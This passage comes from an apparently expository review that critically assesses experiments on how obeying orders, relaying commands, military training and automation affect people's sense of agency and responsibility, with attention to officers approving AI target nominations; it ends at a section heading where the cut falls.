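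Caspar and colleagues suggest that loss of choice may be responsible, citing *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013). In that experiment, 23 participants pressed one prescribed key, any of three keys or any of seven, and every key produced the same tone. The reported average timing errors, measured with the clock method, imply total binding of about 12 ms with one key, 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven, though only the difference between one key and seven was statistically reliable.

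Part of this trend is suspect. When a tone followed the key press, participants misjudged the time of the press by almost the same amount (11 to 13 ms) no matter how many keys they could choose from. The key-press part of binding varied only because the baseline varied. With seven keys, participants made unusually large errors about presses that no tone followed. Judgements of the tone are better evidence. The tone seemed to move 20 to 24 ms towards the press when participants had a choice of keys, and 11 ms away from it when they had none.

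Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, found a similar pattern with interval estimates. The 22 participants whose data they analysed either pressed an arrow key prescribed on screen or chose among two, three or four arrow keys. Their estimates averaged 432 ms with one option, 419 with two, 413 with three and 407 with four, and they reported more control with more options. Nobody was hurt and no authority figure gave them orders, so a loss of choice can apparently lengthen interval estimates by itself.

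However, going from two options to one added only 13 ms, whereas orders added 67 and 58.5 ms in the experiments by Caspar and colleagues. Participants had little reason to care which arrow they pressed, but good reason to care whether they shocked someone. Losing a choice may have a larger effect when the choice matters, so the difference is not necessarily due to the authority.

Other studies disagree on whether choice affects binding. In *Choosing, Doing, and Controlling*, participants either chose or were told which level of painful heat or mild electrical stimulation to produce, and did so with an active or a passive movement. Free choice and active movement each contributed to binding. But in *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021) restricted which key people could press and when, and found no evidence in three experiments that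 either restriction affected binding. Their participants did report less control, and Weller (2020) writes that most studies have found higher explicit judgements of agency under free choice. The evidence that a loss of choice lowers people's judgements of agency is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakens binding.

The most useful test of the authority's role comes from a different research group, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024). In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, they ran the money version online in the Netherlands during the pandemic. The experimenter explained the game in a video call and then left, and a recording gave the instructions. Participants were always agents, and the victim did not exist. Half the participants began with free choice and half with orders.

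The 42 participants in the analysis gave average estimates of 348 ms under free choice and 370 ms under orders, so the effect does not require an experimenter standing over people. The order of the blocks made no detectable difference to the effect, which addresses the concern that the original result came from drift over the session. Whether participants took the money made no detectable difference either. However, the increase was about 21 ms, less than a third of the original 67 ms. The absence of an authority figure could explain the smaller effect, but so could distractions at home or doubts about whether the victim was real. The researchers did not check for such doubts.

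Losing a choice and obeying an authority may also be hard to separate in principle. In Barlas and Kopp's task, a wrong key produced an error message, but in the 2021 experiment by Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, both buttons worked on every trial whatever the instruction. Those participants could have refused, so they lost the choice only in the sense that they felt they ought to obey. An authority may weaken the sense of agency by making people feel unable to take an option they still have. An officer's "reject" button is a similar option, and how free the officer feels to press it probably depends more on the officer's superiors than on the software. To isolate the effect of authority, an experimenter would have to remove the same important choice in every condition and vary only who or what removed it.

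### The instruction, attention and small samples

Caspar, Beyer and colleagues went further than *Only giving orders?* in controlling for the extra event of hearing an order. They gave a spoken instruction in both conditions, saying "You can decide" before free choices and "Give a shock" or "Don't give a shock" before ordered ones. Among the 25 people who did this task at an ordinary computer, binding averaged 192 ms under free choice and 176 ms under orders. This 16 ms difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but it was only about a quarter of the original 67 ms effect. Hearing an instruction only in the ordered condition may therefore have contributed to the original effect, although other parts of the set-up had also changed.

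Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. If people absorbed in a decision miss a share of the time that passes, their estimates should shorten more for long gaps than for short ones, as they did in Barlas and Kopp's experiment. Having four options instead of one made little or no difference at a delay of 100 ms, but shortened estimates by about 33 ms at 300 ms and 47 ms at 500 ms. The causal account could explain this too, because a bias towards a short expected gap would also affect estimates of long gaps most.

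Barlas and Obhi argue that their baselines cancel out any difference in mental effort. This works for the key press, since participants also chose among the keys in that baseline. It doesn't work for the tone, which is the more convincing part of their result, because participants pressed nothing in the tone baseline and so made no choice. The interval estimates in the coercion experiments have no such baseline.

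Caspar, Beyer and colleagues tried to separate deciding from acting. Participants learned which button delivered the shock only after the instruction, so they could decide what to do before they prepared a movement. The researchers' conclusion that their conditions differed only in "volition per se" seems too strong. Participants outside the scanner still took longer to press under free choice (1.16 seconds) than under orders (1.02 seconds), which suggests that some of the extra thinking continued until they acted.

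The N1 results count against the simplest attention explanation, though. If participants were too preoccupied with their decision to follow the passage of time, they should also have responded less to the tone, but free choice produced a larger N1. Attention could still explain the results if free choosers neglected the passing time while listening closely for the tone. This is plausible, and the experiments don't rule it out. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* includes attention among the factors that may underlie binding in general, so the problem is not confined to studies of orders.

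The coercion effect was 67 and 58.5 ms in the original experiments, but 21 ms online and 16 ms at the computer in the 2021 study. Sample size may also help explain this drop, because small studies that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it, and the second experiment by Caspar and colleagues analysed only 20 people. The later studies also weakened the social pressure or matched the instructions, so a face-to-face order could still have a larger effect than they suggest.

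The reports of lost control have held up much better. On average, the online participants rated their autonomy at 6.0 under free choice and 2.5 under orders. Nobody knows how many milliseconds correspond to a noticeable change in experience, so the shortness of 20 ms is not a good reason to dismiss the loss of agency. But the later studies provide less support than the original ones for the claim that orders *strongly* weaken the immediate feeling of agency as well as people's judgements.

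### Why some people keep their sense of agency

Caspar, Beyer and colleagues designed the 2021 study to investigate how much the effect varies between people, which an average doesn't show. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. The agent lay in the scanner and watched a live video of the victim's hand, while the victim and the experimenter sat next door. The agent earned 5p for each shock. The researchers analysed data from 25 people who were scanned, 14 of them women.

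On average, orders had no effect on binding in these participants, which was 73 ms under free choice and 74 ms under orders, but their ratings of responsibility fell from 855 to 316 on a sliding scale. The researchers suggest that the experimenter's absence from the room weakened the coercion. That may be part of the explanation, but the online participants in the study by Akyüz and colleagues showed a coercion effect with no experimenter present. Being in a scanner does not always abolish the effect either. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025) also measured binding in a scanner and found a reduced sense of agency under orders in a study of 24 civilians and 19 officer cadets, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*.

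In the 2021 study, the effect of coercion on binding averaged zero but varied widely between people (SD = 49 ms). Binding was weaker under orders in some people and stronger in others. Those whose binding did not weaken had relatively more activity under orders in the medial frontal gyrus, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, as did those whose felt responsibility did not drop. The coercion effects on binding and on responsibility ratings correlated modestly (r = 0.38), which gives some support to the view that the two measures share a common basis.

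Earlier research had found this region active when people resolve a conflict between two plans of action, or hold back an action they intended. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues therefore suggest that some participants kept trying to act on their own intentions, which clashed with the orders. The orders to shock or not to shock came at random, so a participant who consistently preferred one or the other would not have wanted to do what the experimenter ordered on every trial.

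The link does not appear to come from skill at judging time, since it remained when the researchers controlled for how closely each person's estimates followed the real delays. But it is a correlation among 25 people, in a region that contributes to several mental processes. Stronger volition might preserve the sense of agency, or people who feel responsible for an ordered act might experience more conflict about it. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could learn to keep their sense of agency under orders.

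### Weaker responses to the victim's pain

People also seem to respond less to a victim's pain when they inflict it on orders. In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), participants rated shocks as less painful when they had delivered them on orders, even though they knew the intensity was the same. Brain scans taken as they watched the victim receive these shocks showed less activity in several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which are associated with empathy for pain. Activity patterns that researchers use as signatures of vicarious pain and guilt were also weaker, and participants felt less responsible.

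The researchers suggest that empathy may weaken because people feel less responsible and less guilty. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests instead that someone who must obey or risk punishment might benefit from caring less about the victim. In that case, empathy could fall even without a reduced sense of agency. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the orders lowered felt responsibility and empathy at the same time.

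In the 2021 study, when participants had a free choice, those who gave many shocks showed less activity in brain areas involved in thinking about other people's minds than those who gave few. Under orders, this activity was similarly high in both groups. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to think about the victim when they can place responsibility on whoever gave the order. This may be compatible with the weaker response to pain, since the 2021 analysis covered the period from the instruction to the tone, whereas the 2020 result concerned the response to seeing the shock. Obedient participants may think about the victim beforehand and still react less to the pain.

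### Did a weaker sense of agency lead to more harm?

The experiments with orders do not show that people did more harm because they felt less agency. The experiments could hardly have shown this, because the experimenters decided how much harm to order and nearly everyone complied. In the 2021 study, the instructions called for a shock on half of the ordered trials, and participants in the scanner disobeyed an average of 1.4 orders out of 48. The University of Amsterdam says that participants in the 2020 study gave more shocks on orders than by choice. This is good evidence that orders can increase harm, but it doesn't show that a weaker sense of agency was the reason.

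Free choice also did not reliably restrain people. In the first experiment by Caspar and colleagues, agents gave an average of 31 shocks when they chose freely, compared with the 30 that the experimenter ordered. In the second, they freely gave about 19. Caspar and colleagues also found that more empathetic women showed a larger drop in binding when their own actions caused harm. One would not expect this if weaker binding were a sign of the detachment that makes cruelty easy.

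To study how agency relates to harm, researchers need a task in which a fair number of people refuse orders. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes such a task, in which volunteers are ordered to give shocks. Volunteers who felt more responsible, and who felt worse about the shocks, refused more of the orders. This fits the idea that a sense of responsibility protects against harmful obedience. But refusing could also make people feel more responsible, because they have made their own decision. The result does not show that the immediate feeling of agency affects obedience, because felt responsibility is a judgement.

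Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says "No!"*, scanned 57 people who received orders to shock a victim on 80 of the 120 trials in each of two runs. The researchers expected people with stronger binding to refuse more often. Participants who refused more often showed more activity in the angular gyrus, the temporoparietal junction and medial prefrontal areas before trials in which they obeyed an order to shock. Tricoche and colleagues think that this activity may have strengthened their sense of agency or helped them deal with a conflict between themselves and others. These regions have several functions, so the activity is weak evidence that agency in particular played a role. The same people also showed more activity in areas related to empathy and guilt after obeying, so concern for the victim could explain their refusals at least as well.

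## Soldiers, commanders and intermediaries in a chain of command

An order may weaken the sense of agency of the person who obeys it, but experiments have found little sign that it strengthens that of the person who gave it. Armies nonetheless hold officers responsible for what their soldiers do on their orders. This finding matters for AI target nominations because the officer who approves one usually acts under a superior's authority and tells someone else to fire.

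### Does the commander gain what the subordinate loses?

*Only giving orders?*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Emilie Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard, sets out two hypotheses. Under the "socially optimistic" hypothesis, commanders feel strong agency over what others do on their orders, so at least one person feels like the author of the harm. Under the "socially pessimistic" hypothesis, nobody feels that way, because the commander makes the decision but the subordinate carries it out.

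In the first experiment, 36 women worked in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided on each of 60 trials whether to give the victim a painful shock to earn 5 cents, while the commander watched. In the coercion condition, the commander stood beside the agent and told her what to do, and both earned 5 cents per shock. The agent and the commander each estimated the time between the agent's key press and the tone that followed it.

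| Average interval estimate | Agent decides, commander watches | Commander decides, agent obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander | 475 ms | 477 ms |

When the agents obeyed, their time estimates rose by 50 ms. The order came from another volunteer, who also took a turn as the victim, so the coercion effect does not require an order from an experimenter or anyone with lasting authority.

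The commanders' estimates were practically the same whether they made the decision or merely watched. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is substantial evidence against a change of about 56 ms, the coercion effect the researchers expected from earlier work, but a much smaller gain in agency remains possible. Yet the commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5% when they gave the orders, not reliably lower than the 89% they reported as free agents. They rated it at 41% when they obeyed.

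The researchers suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they *should*. But the commanders may have meant what they said, since a person can judge herself responsible for an act that someone else performs. The interval estimates also put commanders at a disadvantage, because people perceive an interval as shorter when their own finger moves, even if someone else pushes it, and commanders moved no finger in either condition. This could explain why people gave longer estimates when they decided as commanders (477 ms) than when they decided as agents (437 ms), even if their sense of agency was the same.

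The second experiment gave the commander a key of her own. When she pressed "shock" or "no shock", an instruction appeared on the agent's screen. The agent then pressed a key, and the tone followed. There were three conditions, and the researchers analysed data from 31 women:

- With predictable orders, the instruction matched the commander's choice and the agent had to follow it.
- With unpredictable orders, the agent also had to follow the instruction, but it matched the commander's choice only half the time.
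- In the free-choice condition, the instruction matched the commander's choice but the agent could ignore it.

The agents' estimates averaged 372 ms under free choice, 413 ms with predictable orders and 411 ms with unpredictable ones. The coercion effect of about 40 ms remained even though every condition included an instruction, and it was about the same whether or not the order reflected what the commander wanted.

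The commanders now estimated the gap between their *own* key press and the tone, wearing headphones so they could not hear the agent's key. Their estimates did not differ reliably between the three conditions, but their responsibility ratings were 90% with predictable orders, 64% with unpredictable ones and 42% when the agent could ignore the orders.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard take this as support for the pessimistic hypothesis. However, the commander freely chose which key to press in all three conditions, and a tone always followed. Only her control over the shock varied. If binding depends on choosing an action, or on causing any effect at all, her estimates should have stayed the same even if she felt strong agency throughout. To show that commanding weakens agency, the experiment needed a condition in which the same woman pressed a key that caused the tone directly. The researchers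 tested agents who did this, but could not compare them with the commanders, whose interval also included the agent's response time.

The two experiments therefore count against a large transfer of agency to the commander, but they do not show that commanders feel little agency. The design may also have encouraged people to share responsibility, because each participant, unlike a real general, knew that she would play all three roles.

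Commanding did not consistently lead to more harm either. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than as free agents (29.2). In the second, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3) than as free agents (36.3). The researchers suggest this was because victims in the second experiment couldn't see who had made the decision, so free agents could appear to be following a commander's instruction. They proposed this after seeing the results, but it is plausible. If it is right, behaviour may depend more on whether other people can trace a decision than on how the decision feels to the person making it.

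The paper also links psychopathic traits to a weaker sense of agency in commanders than in free agents, but this exploratory finding came from the first experiment only. The link was with impulsivity and poor self-control, not callousness, although the paper's discussion attributes it to "primary psychopathy", the callous kind.

### Passing on an order, and giving one to a robot

Many people who give orders are passing on someone else's. This may make it easier for them to harm others. In one version of Milgram's experiment, participants watched another person give the shocks, and obedience rose from 65% to 92.5%.

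Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared commanders, who decided on an order, with intermediaries, who relayed one. On each trial, the participant heard either "you can decide" or an instruction from the experimenter, then pressed a button to tell an executor whether to shock the victim. The executor was always human for intermediaries, but for commanders it was sometimes a robot, a simple machine that pressed the button. Participants watched the executor and the victim's hand on video. The researchers ran the task once in an fMRI scanner and once with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp.

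| Role | Felt responsibility, fMRI study | Felt responsibility, EEG study |
|---|---|---|
| Commander with a robot executor | 82% | 86% |
| Commander with a human executor | 81% | 76% |
| Intermediary with a human executor | 56% | 56% |

People felt less responsible when they relayed an order than when they decided on one. Their interval estimates, collected only in the EEG study, did not differ between the three roles. The Bayes factor was 0.036, which is strong evidence against a difference among the 28 people in this analysis.

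Unlike the commanders in the second 2018 experiment, these participants lost their choice in one condition, but this made no difference to binding. The result gives the pessimistic hypothesis some support, since it suggests that deciding adds little to the feeling of agency when someone else carries out the decision. But participants never gave the shock themselves, so Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that agency could have been equally low or equally high in all three roles. The experimenter also gave the orders through headphones from outside the room, which may have been too weak a form of coercion to affect binding.

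By contrast, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, the 2025 study of 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, reports that people in both the agent's and the commander's role had a lower sense of agency when following orders than when deciding freely. Commanders under orders were presumably passing on someone else's decision, as the intermediaries did in the 2022 study. Both samples are small, and it remains unclear whether relaying an order feels different from giving one, apart from what people say about their responsibility.

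#### Responses to the victim's pain

The brain scans showed no reliable difference between the three roles in how strongly people responded to the shocks. With 23 usable participants, the study had a good chance of detecting only very large differences, so this result is weak evidence against smaller ones.

Caspar and colleagues also compared these participants with the people who had pressed the shock button themselves in the 2020 experiment on victims' pain. People who had both decided and acted responded more strongly than intermediaries or commanders with a human executor in several brain regions that the researchers link to empathy and social perception. A more specific measure was a pattern of brain activity that researchers use as a signature of seeing someone else in pain. On this measure, people who had both decided and acted responded reliably more than intermediaries but not reliably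 more than commanders.

This is some evidence that distance from the act weakens the response to its victim. But the comparison is between different people in different experiments, and the 2022 participants had both an executor and a victim to watch, which may have divided their attention.

EEG recordings showed a positive voltage, the P3, that peaked about 0.4 seconds after the tone and was larger when participants saw the victim receive a shock. This increase was greater when participants commanded a robot than when they commanded a human. It did not reliably differ between commanders and intermediaries when a human carried out the orders.

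A control study used a robot throughout and compared painful shocks with painless ones that produced a similar twitch. Among the 20 people analysed, painful shocks increased the P3 by 4.2 microvolts in commanders and 2.0 in intermediaries, so the P3 was probably not just a response to the twitch.

The researchers suggest that people can shift responsibility onto a human executor but not onto a machine, and therefore respond more to the pain when a machine carries out their order. The ratings in the EEG study fit this explanation, at 86% with a robot and 76% with a human, but those in the fMRI study were almost identical. Another possible explanation is that a human executor draws more attention away from the victim.

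Whether the executor was a robot or a human had no visible effect on how many shocks people ordered. They ordered an average of 24.1 shocks out of 60 from the robot and 24.3 from the human in the fMRI study, and 22.6 and 22.5 in the EEG study. If they felt more responsible when commanding the robot, that did not lead them to order fewer shocks.

The robot in these experiments acted after the human decision, so its closest military parallel is a launcher that fires once an officer approves. The results give a weak reason to expect that officer to feel at least as responsible as one who gives the order to a human crew. They provide no evidence about an officer deciding on a target that software has nominated, because that software acts before the human decision.

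#### Agency and the number of shocks

Commanders in the EEG study could choose how many shocks to order, so it also comes closer than the obedience experiments to testing whether a weak sense of agency goes with more harm. Commanders with longer interval estimates ordered more shocks (r = 0.44), while those who felt more responsible ordered fewer (r = −0.39).

Caspar and colleagues conclude that people with a high sense of agency tend to treat the victim better. But they had converted each person's estimates to z-scores, so the correlation reflects how that person's estimates differed between the commander and intermediary roles, not how strong their sense of agency is in general. Ordering many shocks could also lead people to distance themselves from the results, which would reverse the direction of cause.

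### Cadets, officers and privates

Results from civilians who obey an experimenter for an hour may not apply to people who take orders for a living. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) describes two studies with Belgian soldiers. Participants could again shock a partner for money, by choice or on the experimenter's orders.

The first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. Half the participants took orders from an army captain in uniform and half from a scientist in ordinary clothes. Who gave the orders made no detectable difference, even among the cadets.

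Orders lengthened the civilians' interval estimates but not the cadets'. For the cadets, the Bayes factor was 0.26, which is substantial evidence against a coercion effect. The researchers then compared the two groups to see whether the cadets kept their sense of agency under orders or lacked it even when they were free. Under free choice, the cadets' estimates were reliably longer than the civilians' (average z-scores of −0.03 and −0.17). Under orders, the groups did not differ reliably. The researchers conclude that the cadets' estimates were already long when they chose freely, and suggest that people who regularly receive orders may come to experience free actions much as they experience ordered ones.

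The z-scores show that free choice shortened the civilians' estimates relative to their own averages and made little difference to the cadets', but they do not show that the cadets' estimates were long. A cadet who writes numbers around 300 ms in every condition and one who writes numbers around 600 ms would both get z-scores near zero, although on the usual interpretation the first has a much stronger sense of agency.

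It is also doubtful that military life caused the difference. The researchers tested the cadets at the beginning of their training, when they had hardly had time to get used to obeying orders. The cadets were also younger than the civilians, with an average age of 18.6 compared with 21.9.

The second study compared first-year cadets with two groups that had served for about five years, senior cadets and privates. The senior cadets had trained as officers and become lieutenants. The privates had mostly carried out orders, and their training had emphasized accountability less. The table includes the N1, the brain's early response to the tone. A more negative N1 means a stronger response.

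| Group | Did orders reliably lengthen interval estimates? | N1, free choice (microvolts) | N1, under orders (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets (28) | No | −10.3 | −7.7 |
| Senior cadets (30) | Yes | −10.9 | −10.7 |
| Privates (27) | No | −7.8 | −6.9 |

Like the civilians in the first study, the senior cadets estimated shorter intervals when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The researchers take this to mean that officer training restores a sense of agency that military life had reduced. The seniors' N1 also stayed strong under orders, and the researchers suggest that officer training protects the brain's processing of outcomes when people obey.

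Which group appears vulnerable to orders depends on the measure. Senior cadets were the only military group whose sense of agency fell on the interval estimates when they obeyed, while junior cadets were the only group with a reliable drop on the N1. Officer training may therefore be associated with a stronger sense of agency when officers are free to decide, but these results don't suggest that it protects this feeling against orders.

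### Training or self-selection?

Officers may differ from privates because of their training, or because different people become officers. The researchers considered this and carried out several checks.

In the first study, the cadets scored lower on impulsivity and higher on social dominance than the civilians, but neither trait predicted the coercion effect. Civilians who thought they would suit military life did not respond more like cadets. These results make some forms of self-selection a less likely explanation, though only those the questionnaires could detect.

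According to Medical Xpress (2020), the researchers checked which junior cadets were still in the army three years after the second study, and found that those with a strong sense of agency and strong responses to outcomes were more likely to have left. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency because cadets with a weak one drop out.

This is good evidence that dropout does not explain the senior cadets' results, but it suggests that selection could explain the privates'. If people with a strong sense of agency tend to leave the army, those who remain after five years will have a weaker one on average, even if service has not changed anybody. The researchers did not follow any privates over time, so this is only a possibility.

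Selection on entry is another possible explanation. Senior cadets have a master's degree, while privates need only an elementary school certificate. The researchers argue that education cannot easily explain the N1 results, since junior and senior cadets had a similar N1 under free choice despite five years' difference in education. This argument is reasonable, but it does not rule out differences in background or temperament between people who apply to become officers and people who enlist as privates.

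Comparing junior with senior cadets is the fairest test of training, since both groups chose to become officers. Their z-scores under free choice did not differ reliably (p = 0.078). Senior cadets did differ clearly from privates, but those two groups differ in much more than training. The follow-up makes one rival explanation unlikely, and an effect of officer training is plausible, but the evidence for that effect is thin.

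In the 2025 imaging study, binding varied with activity in several brain regions, including the occipital lobe, the frontal gyri and the precuneus, but the researchers found no difference between military and civilian participants after correcting for multiple comparisons. They infer that people's daily environments have minimal influence on the neural basis of moral decisions, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

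The newer study's military participants had also learned to take responsibility for their actions, according to the BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025). Cleeremans, one of the researchers, says in it that "being a mere executant" might change the results. The senior cadets of 2020 had also resembled civilians, so the new finding fits the old one. Neither finding shows that privates would respond in the same way.

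### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse criminal orders, so it matters how refusing feels to them. In the second experiment of 2018, agents who were free to ignore the commander did so on about a third of trials, but their interval estimates were no shorter when they did. By this measure, refusing did not strengthen their sense of agency, even though a person who refuses has clearly made their own decision.

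Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, studied refusal directly. They scanned 53 third- and fourth-year officer cadets and compared them with 56 civilians who had done the same task in their earlier experiment. The experimenter told participants that they did not have to follow the instructions, because nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies without this reminder.

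The cadets refused less often than the civilians. In the run that measured binding, 62% of cadets refused to give a shock on at least a tenth of trials, compared with 75% of civilians. However, five civilians and no cadets repeatedly gave shocks that the experimenter had told them not to give. Money may have contributed to this difference, since civilians kept what they earned from shocks while the cadets' earnings went to charity.

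Participants estimated longer intervals when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, and this seemed especially true of the cadets. Tricoche and colleagues conclude that cadets have a reduced sense of agency when they disobey. They suggest that soldiers find it harder to decide to refuse and, because their training has accustomed them to obey, do not take full authorship of that decision.

*A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*, a summary of the project that also produced the study of 19 cadets and 24 civilians, reports this finding without qualification, but the evidence for it is weak. The interaction between group and disobedience was barely significant (p = 0.049), and its Bayes factor of 0.33 somewhat favours no interaction. When the researchers used the error in milliseconds instead of z-scores, the difference between cadets and civilians disappeared.

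A second finding seems to contradict the first. Cadets who refused more often had shorter interval estimates overall (r = −0.43), which would mean a stronger sense of agency. Tricoche and colleagues suggest that frequent refusers engage their emotions and self-reflect, which strengthens their sense of agency and enables them to disobey.

Part of this correlation could be an artefact of the z-scores. Suppose disobeying lengthens everyone's estimates by one standard deviation. A cadet who disobeys on 10% of trials has average z-scores of −0.1 for obeying and 0.9 for disobeying. A cadet who disobeys on half of them has −0.5 and 0.5. If the researchers gave the two kinds of trial equal weight, the overall averages would be 0.4 and 0. The more disobedient cadet would appear to have more agency, although disobeying affected both equally. With the plain error scores, which avoid this problem, the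 correlation was weaker (r = −0.29) and the Bayes factor was inconclusive.

The cadets' accounts of their own feelings were more consistent. Those who refused more orders reported feeling more responsible (r of about 0.3) and feeling worse and sorrier about the shocks (r between 0.47 and 0.65). The links with feeling bad and sorry were stronger in cadets than in civilians. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have described their feelings to fit what they had done.

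In the scans, cadets and civilians appeared to use similar brain networks. The rate of refusal was more closely related in cadets than in civilians to activity in the right temporoparietal junction, the precuneus and the insula while obeying an order to shock. Tricoche and colleagues interpret this as a more emotional form of empathy, but warn that these regions have many functions.

### Could training strengthen the sense of agency?

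Several of these researchers propose responsibility training. The 2018 paper suggests that it could protect people against the loss of responsibility under coercion, and the 2020 paper expresses hope for a "culture of responsibility" in organisations. Tricoche and colleagues want soldiers to have both legal instruction and practical exercises that make them aware of how obedience can become a conditioned response. Haggard was more cautious, telling Medical Xpress that the 2020 results open up the possibility of such training if longitudinal studies follow them up.

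None of the studies tested a training programme. In their 2022 paper, Caspar and colleagues cite the 2020 study as showing that a training session emphasising responsibility can enhance the sense of agency, but that study had no training session. It compared people who had spent five years becoming officers with people who had not, and those five years also included a university education, a higher rank and practice in giving orders. Any of these could matter more than lessons about responsibility.

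The suggestion that training can strengthen soldiers' sense of agency still needs a proper trial, which would randomly assign soldiers to responsibility training or ordinary instruction and test them before and after. Privates would be the most informative group, since their sense of agency is thought to be the most reduced. The trial should also measure whether trained soldiers refuse more harmful orders, because a shorter interval estimate would not protect a victim if the soldier still obeyed. The 2020 study could not examine this because almost nobody disobeyed.

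## Experiments with autopilots, computer assistance and machine suggestions

A machine can weaken people's sense of agency without ordering them to do anything. In an early experiment with a simulated autopilot, participants felt less like the cause of a manoeuvre as the computer took over more steps. Results from later experiments were more mixed, and in some, people felt more in control with a computer's help than without it. In most of those cases, the participants already had a goal and the computer helped them reach it. An officer who approves AI target nominations is in nearly the opposite position, because the software proposes the goal and the officer confirms it.

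### An autopilot that takes over step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, to supervise a simulated flight. When another aircraft got in the way, the computer circled it in red. The next steps were to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged, and after a delay a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

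The computer always detected the conflict. The four levels of automation differed in who took the remaining steps:

| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Computer | Computer | Participant |
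| Full automatic control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant completed a block of nine trials at each level, with the blocks in random order. The delay between the engagement and the message was 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, and each delay occurred three times per block. After every trial, participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. At the end of each block, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

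With each increase in automation, participants perceived a longer delay and felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre.

The third level most resembles approving a nomination, because the computer detected the problem, selected the response and set it up, and the participant only pressed the button. The delay seemed longer at this level than when participants chose the heading themselves, although it began with the same button press. Berberian and colleagues infer that the work people do before an action, such as choosing between alternatives, contributes to their sense of agency over its result. However, they describe no way for participants to reject the computer's heading, so pressing the button was closer to following an instruction than to accepting a suggestion.

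The fully automatic level is harder to interpret because there was no key press, so participants estimated the delay from the green light and sound instead. People perceive a delay as shorter when their own finger has moved, even if someone else pushed it. Estimates should therefore be longer at this level whether or not automation affects agency, so the evidence for a graded effect comes from the other three levels.

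Automation also made no reliable difference at the shortest delay, 750 ms, which is the only one within the range used in the coercion experiments (200 to 800 ms). Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task. But they could easily have missed a small effect, because they collected only three estimates of each delay per participant at each level and seem to have counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.01.

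Differences in attention could also produce this pattern, even if the sense of agency were unchanged. People who had worked out a heading might still be thinking about it during the delay and miss some of the time that passed. If they missed a tenth of it, their estimates would be 75 ms too short at the shortest delay and 225 ms too short at the longest. People who only pressed a button would miss less, so delays would seem longer with more automation, especially the long ones.

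Berberian and colleagues also report that each person's estimates and ratings correlated strongly (average r = −0.84), which they take as support for intentional binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation covers only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Participants really were doing less as automation increased, so the drop in their ratings may simply be an accurate report of this.

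The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the longer estimates as a sign of weaker perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. This fits the causal account of binding, because a computer that has chosen and set the heading is a competing cause.

### Help with a movement that the user has chosen

In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues tested computer assistance with a movement. Participants still made the decision themselves, which was the first task the computer took over in the autopilot experiment. The 24 participants in the analysis moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to whichever of two targets they chose, while software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. Hitting the target caused a beep after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and participants estimated this delay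 in 36 trials at each of four levels of assistance.

| Assistance | Strength of the pull | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −17 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16 ms |
| Medium | 6 | +10 ms |
| High | 9 | +5 ms |

At the mild and medium levels, the software helped only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high level, the pointer travelled to the target even if the person stopped. The only significant difference between neighbouring levels was the 26 ms between mild and medium assistance. Coyle and colleagues conclude that a computer may be able to help people up to a "tipping point" without reducing their sense of agency. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild assistance, so they did not keep their sense of agency merely because they were unaware of the help.

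The evidence for a threshold is weak. The overall difference between the four levels was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the standard deviations were between 70 and 86 ms. With so much variation between people, a gradual decline could also produce one significant step and two non-significant ones. The result for high assistance is also puzzling. People should have felt the least agency there because the pointer moved by itself, yet their estimates were slightly shorter than with medium assistance. Coyle wrote in 2013 that the finding needed replication before anyone could say how far it generalises.

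Coyle and colleagues also designed the task so that the computer would rarely misidentify the target the person wanted, and they suggest studying what happens when it does. This question is central for targeting software, because an officer's sense of agency over a strike on the wrong building may be quite different from that over a strike that went as intended.

### When assistance strengthens the sense of agency

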